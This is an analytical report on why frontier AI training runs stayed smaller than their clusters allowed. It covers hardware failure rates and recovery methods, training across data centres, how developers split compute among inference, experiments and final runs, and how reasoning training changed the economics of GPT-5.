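Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference. They attribute the 18 minutes to "estimates from our studies" in one passage and to production data in another. A likely source is *Revisiting Reliability*, which they don't cite. One of its two research clusters had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, which works out to one every 18 minutes for 98,304 GPUs. The other had 2.34, almost the same rate as the 32,000-GPU job. If the first cluster is the source, the 18 minutes is a projection from much smaller jobs. Alternatively, Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster may have had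 more failures per server, perhaps because the equipment was newer.

The interruption rate in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two rates. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026), a comparison of recovery methods, reports more than 400 interruptions in 54 days. The exact figure was reportedly 419 on 16,384 GPUs, or 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. Lee and colleagues round the rate to 4 and project a failure every 30 minutes on 96,000 GPUs.

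The next table applies each rate to 98,304 GPUs with a 10-minute recovery:

| Source of the rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 51 minutes | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 31 minutes | 68% |
| Meta's less reliable research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The failure rate varies by site and by month. On the less reliable research cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year as engineers fixed some faults and others appeared. All three rates are for servers of eight GPUs, whereas a fault in a GB200 rack can stop 72 GPUs.

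In 2024, Patel and Nishball estimated that network links alone would cause the first failure on a new 100,000-GPU cluster after 26 minutes, or 42 minutes with a design that used half as many optical transceivers. The 26-minute estimate assumed that each link would last five years on average. Meta's experience was much better than this assumption implies. At the assumed failure rate, its 32,000-GPU job would have had about 18 link failures a day, twice its actual number of interruptions from all causes.

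The failure rate explains much of the difference between Meta's two results. The share of time lost rose from about 4% on 32,000 GPUs to 56% on 98,000, a factor of 14. The number of GPUs tripled, the assumed failure rate per server was 2.8 times as high, and each recovery took about 1.6 times as long, which multiply to about 14. Without the higher failure rate, the loss would have been about 20%.

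### Restarting one replica at a time

Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data. The test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. The replicas exchange gradients once per step, so they depend on each other much less than the GPUs within a replica do.

When a GPU fails, the run proceeds as follows:

1. The other replicas wait for the missing gradients. After 60 seconds they treat the replica as lost.
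2. They form a new group without it, repeat the interrupted step if necessary, and continue with 11 replicas.
3. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a new server, restarts its software and reconnects its own 8,192 GPUs.
4. When it is ready, it copies the current state of the model from a healthy replica while the others train the next step.
5. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. It has done no training, but after adding up the gradients and applying the total, all 12 replicas have the same model again.

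NCCL could not add and remove participants like this, because GPUs control its communication and they handle complicated exceptions poorly. Meta wrote a replacement for the exchange between replicas, in which CPUs add and remove participants while the GPUs still move the data. The replacement was about as fast as NCCL.

Using more, smaller replicas means each failure takes fewer chips offline, but every replica needs enough memory for the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

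Salpekar and colleagues tested the method once on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, by deliberately stopping one replica. This halted the whole run for about three minutes, twice as long as they had expected. A system that smooths sudden changes in power demand added 45 seconds, and a bug added another 45. The run lost about 100 more seconds when the replica rejoined. Each working GPU sustained about 450 × 10¹² FLOP/s before, during and after the failure, the same as without the new method.

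The 80% effective training time is a calculation based partly on that test. It assumes a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute repair and three minutes of complete standstill. For the other seven minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

(The formula as published has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.) The three-minute standstill depends on the fixes for the power system and the bug working as intended. Meta had not yet repeated the test, but planned to when it had 100,000 GPUs "available for training again". The stalls it measured total about 4.7 minutes, which gives 72%.

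Salpekar and colleagues used 256 H100s to test whether the method harms the model, because they could not run that test at full scale. They trained small models, with three billion active parameters, on 500 billion tokens, and removed up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. Progress fluctuated for a while, but the finished models were no worse than those from uninterrupted runs. The researchers acknowledge that results from 256 GPUs may not hold for 100,000, and point out that hardly any company could afford the full-scale comparison.

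### What Google and OpenAI did

Google has reported results for a similar method from the full training run of a released model. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, a run on Google's TPU chips automatically continues with fewer "slices" of chips after a local failure. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the run had to wait for replacement machines. The run keeps about 97% of its speed while the failed slice recovers. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time was spent on these adjustments, and half on rare cases in which the method failed.

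*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) adds that the run used several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. The run therefore used at least 17,920 chips, but the total is not public, so the 93% may come from a run with far fewer than 100,000 chips. Training for Google's first Gemini model reached 97% at a smaller scale.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes MRC, a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and drops a failed path within microseconds. Before MRC, a broken link between a GPU's network adapter and the nearest switch would end the training job. OpenAI uses MRC at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers.

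*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al.) describes two production runs. In one, on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver repeatedly cut four links. The run lost about a quarter of its speed for a minute, then recovered fully. In the other, on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four switches and training continued. A fault in the transceiver on a GPU's network adapter can still stop a run, but this is rare.

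These incidents show that the network can survive faults that used to stop a run, but Araujo and colleagues give no figure for effective training time. MRC also does not address most of the causes on Meta's list. Switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions Meta listed, or 14% if every communication timeout was also a network fault.

### Training across buildings and regions

Clusters of 100,000 H100s usually occupy several buildings, and messages between buildings take longer. In Meta's cluster, compared with two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is:

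- 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building
- 15 times as long between zones
- 30 times as long between buildings

Si and colleagues attribute this mainly to extra switches and longer cables. The connections between zones and buildings also have less capacity. If all the GPUs sent data across them at once, each would get a little over a third of its normal bandwidth. On Meta's Llama 3 network, each would have gotten a seventh. Longer links also cost more. Patel and Nishball put the price of transceivers with a range of up to two kilometers at as much as 2.5 times that of transceivers that reach 50 meters, and the price of longer-range ones at more than ten times.

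Engineers can hide most of the delay by choosing which GPUs exchange data. GPUs that share a single layer's arithmetic sit in the same server or close by. Meta keeps each replica within one building, and only the gradients travel between buildings, once per step, while the GPUs are still calculating. The 450 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU in the four-building test is 46% of an H100's 16-bit peak, or 23% of its 8-bit peak if the test used FP8. Meta reported 390 × 10¹² for Behemoth, on a third as many GPUs. The models were different, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that spreading the chips over four buildings slowed them much.

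Distances between regions are much greater, and there is less public evidence about training across them. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and its *Introducing GPT-4.5* credits Microsoft's Azure "supercomputers", in the plural. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a recorded discussion among the model's developers, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that OpenAI needed more computing power than before and that it "was not available as part of one cluster". None of these statements gives the number of sites, the distance between them or how much speed was lost.

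Tootoonchian also said that GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what OpenAI's systems could keep running, and that a run ten times larger would mainly require better fault tolerance. Early problems slowed the training so much that the projected time to finish was about two years, until the team fixed several of them. Tootoonchian wanted some faults, including those in the network, to be handled without involving the training software, and later co-wrote the paper on MRC, which does this for network faults.

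Google had already trained Gemini Ultra on chips in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023), and it trained Gemini 2.5 the same way. The two runs spent 97% and 93% of their time on useful work, respectively, so interruptions don't seem to have badly disrupted either one. These percentages don't show whether the chips calculated more slowly during training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) describes a newer method that reduces the need for fast links between sites. It splits a run among "learners" that train independently and merge their results piece by piece in the background. If one learner stops, the others don't wait for it. In simulations of 150,000 chips, the share of the cluster doing useful work was 72% with conventional training, 88% with the Gemini 2.5 method and 98% with eight learners.

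In the simulation, each chip failed once a year on average, so the cluster had a failure every 3.5 minutes. Each recovery took tens of seconds, so the 72% can't be compared with Meta's 44%, which assumes each recovery takes 10 minutes. The team tested the method on thousands of real chips, but it came too late to help train the models of 2024 and 2025.

### How much of the gap failures explain

The ceilings calculated earlier for each cluster did not subtract time lost to failures. Dividing 1 by the effective training time gives the factor by which they are too high. For 98,304 GPUs, using Meta's figures for recovery, the factors are:

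| Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Conventional recovery | Meta's replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| 3.8 | 1.48 | 1.13 |
| 6.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Using the stalls Meta measured raises the highest figure for replicas from 1.25 to 1.4. At the highest failure rate, a conventional run that also had to redo the work done since its last checkpoint, with checkpoints every five minutes, could lose a factor of 3.3, but most leading developers seem to have had ways to avoid that. A reasonable range is therefore a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 before the remedies and 1.1 to 1.4 after them. Google's 93.4% corresponds to a factor of 1.07.

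Even the largest of these factors is much smaller than the gap at Meta. At 44% effective time and 40% utilization in BF16, 98,304 H100s could still have performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a single 100-day run, almost three times the estimate for Behemoth.

Failures may have had a larger indirect effect by making it less worthwhile to use the whole cluster for one run. With conventional recovery and a failure every 18 minutes, 98,304 GPUs do the work of about 44,000 that never fail. At 96% effective time, 32,768 GPUs do the work of about 31,000. Tripling the run's size would have made it only 40% faster, and the additional 65,000 GPUs could have done far more on separate jobs.

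If recovery always takes 10 minutes and the share of time lost grows in proportion to the number of chips, adding chips eventually slows a run down. Useful output peaks when effective time falls to 50%, which happens at about 88,000 GPUs at the higher failure rate. Under the alternative formula, in which the 18 minutes excludes recovery, extra chips always help a little. At the lower failure rate, 98,304 GPUs would have made the run 2.5 times as fast, a much larger gain than at the higher rate.

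This could explain why Meta used 32,000 GPUs for Behemoth, but not why the run was so short. In 100 days, those GPUs could have delivered about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice what Behemoth used. At that scale, Meta was losing only 3% to 5% of its training time. Microsoft's MAI-1-preview used even fewer chips.

xAI's experience also suggests that failures did not make large runs impractical. In the four months that xAI had for pretraining Grok 3, 100,000 H100s with 44% effective time could have delivered 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization, or 3.3 × 10²⁶ in FP8 at 35%. The lower estimate for Grok 3 is 3 × 10²⁶. If xAI trained in BF16, it must have kept its chips working for much more than 44% of the time, well before Meta published its remedy. If it trained in FP8, it could have reached that total even with failures as frequent and recoveries as slow as those Meta described.

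## How chips were divided among users, experiments and final runs

Even if a cluster never broke down, a training run could use only the chips that its owner didn't need for other work, such as answering users, testing ideas and training models that are never released. The best evidence on how one company divided its chips comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI owned very few chips in 2024, so its bills from cloud companies cover nearly all the computing it used. The Information and The New York Times reported those costs from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The costs included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent on research that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule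 and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

Epoch AI then estimated that about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 9.6%, paid for the final training runs of released models.

| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
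| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |

The estimate for final runs covers models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, since models come out some time after their training. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The middle of these ranges is about 185 million H100-hours and $390 million. (In BF16 at 40% utilization, that many hours produce 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which supports the higher of the two estimates for GPT-4.5.)

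For the other models, Epoch AI estimated ranges of FLOP and converted them into dollars. GPT-4o's range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $14 million to $70 million at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. The range for the video model Sora Turbo is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the upper end would cost only about $140 million. For reasoning models such as o1, Epoch AI added 1% to 30% of the computation used for their base models.

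These ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the three inputs for GPT-4.5 vary independently, the 80% range for its cost is about $200 million to $750 million, or 4% to 15% of R&D spending. The 9.6% figure could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The $5 billion is uncertain too. With a three-year schedule for research costs, R&D spending would be $6 billion, and the final runs would make up 8% of it. The investor documents were also written before the last quarter of 2024, so their figures for that quarter are projections. Epoch AI considers the totals roughly right because they fit OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses. Even with these uncertainties, the final runs' share of R&D spending would be well below half.

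### What counts as an experiment

The $4.5 billion for other R&D is the remainder after subtracting the final runs. It includes small trials of new methods, larger "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run, basic research, and models that OpenAI trained but did not release. It also includes generating synthetic data, which the European Commission's *Guidelines* would count towards the finished model. Under that definition, the share for released models would be higher than 9.6%, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much higher.

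Many of the experiments prepare for a large run. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as saying on a podcast that a company should test its algorithms before it commits so much money to one run. A mistake in a run that occupies 60,000 chips for four months wastes far more computing than a long series of small tests uses.

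The spending figures don't show whether experiments kept OpenAI from training larger models. The 10% figure would be the same whether the company wanted a larger final run but lacked the chips for it, or chose a smaller model for other reasons and gave the remaining chips to researchers, who can nearly always use more.

### The comparison with MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 was a single case until two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on R&D computing. Both companies had also published enough about most of their models for outsiders to estimate the final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two sets of figures for Epoch AI:

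| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each period with the models released one quarter later, and calculated the cost of a final run as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

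They assumed utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. To account for this range, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Each time, they used the same utilization and price for all of a company's models, so errors for different models did not cancel out.

Utilization in reinforcement learning is even less certain. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same number of FLOP takes five times as many chip-hours at 1% as at 5%, so the choice of range could matter for models with long reinforcement learning.

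MiniMax's share depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02, but the company disclosed too little about it for a precise estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound because the R&D spending still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high because its $216 million in spending covers fees to outside computing services but not the hardware Z.ai owns, which Denain and Wu believe is a small part of the total.

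A company that follows the leaders should be able to copy what works and spend less on experiments. MiniMax fits this idea. Anthropic accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai was also behind the leaders, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, can't settle the question.

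The comparison does show that companies without giant clusters also spend most of their R&D budgets on things other than final training runs. At $2 an hour, Z.ai's $216 million would rent about 12,000 H100s for a year, and MiniMax's $141 million about 8,000. OpenAI's 10% was therefore not unusual, and 100,000-chip clusters did not create the pattern.

### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

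Denain and Wu caution that their percentages measure spending rather than computation. Chips do less arithmetic per dollar during experiments than during a final run, because the chips wait between jobs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to find errors. During a final run, engineers work hard to keep the chips busy.

If OpenAI's final runs reached 40% utilization and the rest of its R&D averaged 20%, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP performed in R&D, instead of 9.6%. The 20% is only an illustration, because nobody has published OpenAI's real utilization for experiments. If OpenAI had ended all its other research, the same budget would have paid for final runs about ten times as large, provided it could find enough chips at connected sites.

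### OpenAI's fleet from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed several years of its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, according to Epoch AI. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

To estimate chip counts from power, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. It divides the added power among Nvidia's products and calculates how many of each that power could run. Newer chips do more work per watt, which is why OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while its power use tripled. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures also include power for cooling and other building equipment, in which case the company had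 fewer chips than estimated.

OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a second estimate. It gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, almost the same as the power method. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, with a 90% range of 297,000 to 773,000, which is about 30% more than the power method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, whereas the spending method requires inferring year-end capacity from annual totals.

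These figures allow a check on the spending breakdown that doesn't use dollars. Take a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the higher estimate for GPT-4.5:

1. At 40% of its BF16 peak, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour.
2. The run therefore takes about 140 million H100-hours.
3. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 during 2024. If it averaged 245,000, it provided about 2.15 billion H100-hours over the year.
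4. The run used about 6.5% of them.

This is close to the 7% of total spending that Epoch AI attributes to final runs. The agreement is encouraging because OpenAI's power and spending figures came out separately, but it is not strong confirmation because both calculations rely on guesses about GPT-4.5. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged only 214,000 chips and the run's share was 7.5%. The share drops to about 5% with the spending-based estimate of fleet size at the end of 2024.

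The run could fill one of OpenAI's largest clusters for a few months and still use only 7% of the company's chip-hours for the year. To finish in 100 days, it would need about 58,500 H100s at once. That is nearly a quarter of OpenAI's average fleet in 2024, and would fill the whole Goodyear campus at its January 2025 size.

In 2025, a larger share of chips went to serving users. OpenAI spent about half of its $16.3 billion on inference, up from about a quarter in 2024. Its inference spending more than quadrupled, from $1.8 billion to about $8 billion, while its R&D spending rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion.

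Even so, OpenAI's researchers had far more chips than before. The three-quarters of its fleet used for R&D at the end of 2024 came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that the half used for R&D at the end of 2025 came to about 900,000. These figures assume that OpenAI divided its chips in the same proportions as its money. If they are roughly right, R&D capacity still grew, though more slowly than it would have without the growth in users. The growth in users therefore can't by itself explain why GPT-5 probably took less computation than GPT-4.5.

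### Why OpenAI could not easily have trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model in early 2025

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, explained to Transformer why OpenAI did not train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in time for GPT-5. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of that size would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, occupying about half of the company's GPUs for three months. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips to answer users and run experiments.

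The number of chips a training run needs depends on its numerical precision. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 186,000 H100s in FP8 at 35% utilization, or about 325,000 in BF16 at 40%. Josh You's minimum of 200,000 therefore implies something close to FP8 training. Transformer also mentions 800,000 H100s, but for a run with 100 times GPT-4's training compute, or about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

According to one estimate in the article, inference took 44% of OpenAI's computing, which would have left about 280,000 GPUs for all training and research. A run on 250,000 would have left 30,000 for everything else, including the experiments needed to decide how to train the next model. With Epoch AI's later figure of 386,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, OpenAI would have had about 216,000 left after inference, too few for the run in BF16 and barely enough in FP8.

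The argument also leaves out the limited number of chips at any one site. OpenAI's largest known site in March 2025, Project Osmium, had chips of mixed ages equivalent to about 156,000 H100s. Even if OpenAI had stopped most of its other research, it would have had to connect several sites for the run.

This convincingly explains why OpenAI had no 10²⁷ FLOP model in mid-2025, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the absence of smaller runs. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs about 37,000 H100s in FP8 or 65,000 in BF16, only 7% to 13% of the fleet that Josh You described. OpenAI had used at least that large a share for GPT-4.5, so it could have matched or exceeded that run with GPT-5 if it had wanted to.

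xAI accepted the sacrifice that Josh You considered irresponsible for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates its fleet at the end of 2024 at about 203,000 H100-equivalents, including rented chips. If it used the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 for Grok 3, one run occupied about half of that fleet. But xAI had less to give up, since Epoch AI thinks it spent less on inference than on R&D in 2024.

The constraint on OpenAI also eased quickly. At the end of 2025, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have needed only 11% to 19% of OpenAI's fleet for three months. Josh You nevertheless expected no new run of that size until 2027. GPT-6 Astra came close to that size in September 2026, at an estimated 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

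### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

The other leading developers had fewer chips than OpenAI or had to share them with a parent company's other businesses. Epoch AI estimates their fleets in H100-equivalents as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets. For Google and Meta, it tries to count only the chips available to their AI labs.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
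| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Meta's AI labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
| xAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives some figures on how the company uses its chips. According to Park's Korean summary of the post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), safety research took 6% of the computing used for AI R&D in the week of July 13 to 20 and made up 12% of the R&D led by AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also gives the 6% figure but describes the 12% as the share of all AI R&D computing that went to AI-led work.

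The figures cover only safety research in a single week, so they don't show how Anthropic divided its chips among users, experiments and final runs. Weekly figures can also change a lot when a large training run starts or ends. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements from inside the company, which could eventually produce more useful figures.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and used most of it for research and training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit Anthropic gave for most of its models in 2026, needs only about 70 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40% utilization. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could provide 40 times that many H100-hours in 100 days. Anthropic therefore probably used most of its R&D computing for something other than the final runs of those models.

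Demand from users also grew quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the third quarter, the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic could have used the chips it gave to long final runs to serve paying customers instead.

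**Meta.** Meta also uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These recommendation systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year and now use large models trained on thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 562,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2024 and used 45% of them for frontier AI (90% range, 25% to 81%).

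Epoch AI calls this split rough. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that share included buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. If 70% of capital spending was for AI and just over half was for the core business, recommendation systems could have received as little as 30% of the AI spending. Industry analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

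These competing uses help explain why Meta's AI researchers did not have its whole fleet, but they probably don't explain why Behemoth's pretraining used so little of the Llama 4 cluster. Meta built that cluster to train frontier models, and Epoch AI doubts that the company shared it with its recommendation teams. The cluster's 129,000 H100s were about half of Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips Meta had for frontier AI. Behemoth's pretraining needed only about 12 days of the cluster's capacity, so Meta must have used most of that capacity for other models and experiments, or left chips idle, but it has not said which.

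**xAI.** By 2026, xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which began renting out its chips:

| Customer | Capacity | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, from May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month |
| Google | 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwell (about 280,000 H100-equivalents), from October 2026 | $920 million a month |
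| Reflection AI, a startup | Unclear | $150 million a month |

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained for xAI after the Anthropic deal. The Google contract would reduce xAI's share to roughly 800,000 unless SpaceX added chips, as it planned to do.

These prices made it expensive for SpaceX to keep chips for its own training. Google's payments come to about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would rent for about $1.1 billion at that price, more than double Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for the run's cost.

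The rentals began too late to explain any gap in 2024 or 2025, but they suggest that by 2026 SpaceX no longer lacked chips for a larger run. In 100 days, about 800,000 H100-equivalents could deliver 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization, more than five times the estimate for Grok 4. SpaceX had enough chips for such a run even after the Google deal, but it would have needed most of them, and it also had users and experiments to support.

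During 2025, xAI seems to have put most of its additional computing into research. SpaceX's filings for its stock market listing show that R&D expenses for infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $1.44 billion that year, while the same expenses for serving users rose by $412 million. The figures include the social network X as well as xAI, and they exclude depreciation of the GPUs. Still, the 3.5-to-1 ratio is consistent with xAI's training runs using a larger share of its clusters' capacity than its rivals' runs did.

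### What the companies have not disclosed

None of these developers has published a full breakdown of its computing by users, experiments and final runs. The figures for OpenAI's spending come from leaks, and the estimates of its final runs come from outsiders. Google said about half of its AI computing in 2025 went to its cloud business. But Epoch AI notes that this half includes some use of Google's own Gemini models, and Google did not say how it divided the other half.

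Outsiders know least about Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI has no good estimate of how many chips either uses for its own frontier models. Microsoft disclosed how many H100s it used for MAI-1-preview, but not what share of its AI team's chips that was. It also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that are probably not in OpenAI's totals. Epoch AI thinks counting those chips could increase OpenAI's fleet by about 25%, and by at most 50%. Without Microsoft's figures, outsiders can't tell whether it kept MAI-1-preview small because customers needed the other chips or because it didn't want a larger model.

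## Why companies chose smaller runs than their clusters allowed

OpenAI did not have enough chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in time for GPT-5, but it could have matched GPT-4.5's training compute with roughly a tenth of its fleet. Instead it released a model that probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It did so partly because a newer kind of training gave much larger gains per dollar than a bigger pretraining run, and partly because it could not yet apply that training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 without delaying the release.

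### How reasoning training changed the costs

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest public account of this decision. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, researchers found ways to use far more reinforcement learning productively. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, such as mathematics questions with known answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

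Epoch AI argues that tripling post-training had come to improve a model at least as much as tripling pretraining. If a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

A developer could also use the new methods to save money. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about ten. With $2 million of the new post-training, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million and get the same performance, reducing the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

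These dollar figures are illustrative. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. The $200 million is also lower than Epoch AI's own estimates for GPT-4.5. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI puts the model's cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4, and the breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies about $390 million. The argument still holds despite these errors, because even a threefold saving would have been worthwhile.

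A more efficient method doesn't by itself explain a smaller run, since OpenAI could have used the savings to make a better model. It could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks either plan would have needed experiments, data and time that OpenAI didn't have. Engineers must test reinforcement learning at length on each new model, and each test takes longer and uses more chips on a large model. They also need many good practice problems, which take time to design and collect.

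Competition added to the time pressure. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding than OpenAI's, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a common name for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024) and saw this as a disaster. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, are consistent with his account. GPT-4.5 could complete longer tasks than GPT-4o but shorter ones than OpenAI's o1 or the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

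Because the limit was temporary, choosing when to release a model also meant choosing its size. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year in the hope of a much larger and better GPT-5. It chose instead to release a reasoning model in the summer of 2025. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one.

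Epoch AI worked this out from outside OpenAI, and the evidence for the company's motives is weaker than the evidence for the returns to reasoning training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of the speedup may have other causes, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

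### Busy chips and a low FLOP count

Reinforcement learning also makes a run look smaller than its chip time would suggest, because chips perform far fewer FLOP per hour while a model is generating its attempts. In 100 days of pretraining in BF16 at 40% utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 100 days of reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, a value within the range that Denain and Wu assume, it delivers only 8.5 × 10²⁵. If a developer divides the 100 days equally between the two, the run totals 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a factor of 1.6 below the ceiling for pretraining alone, even though no chips were idle.

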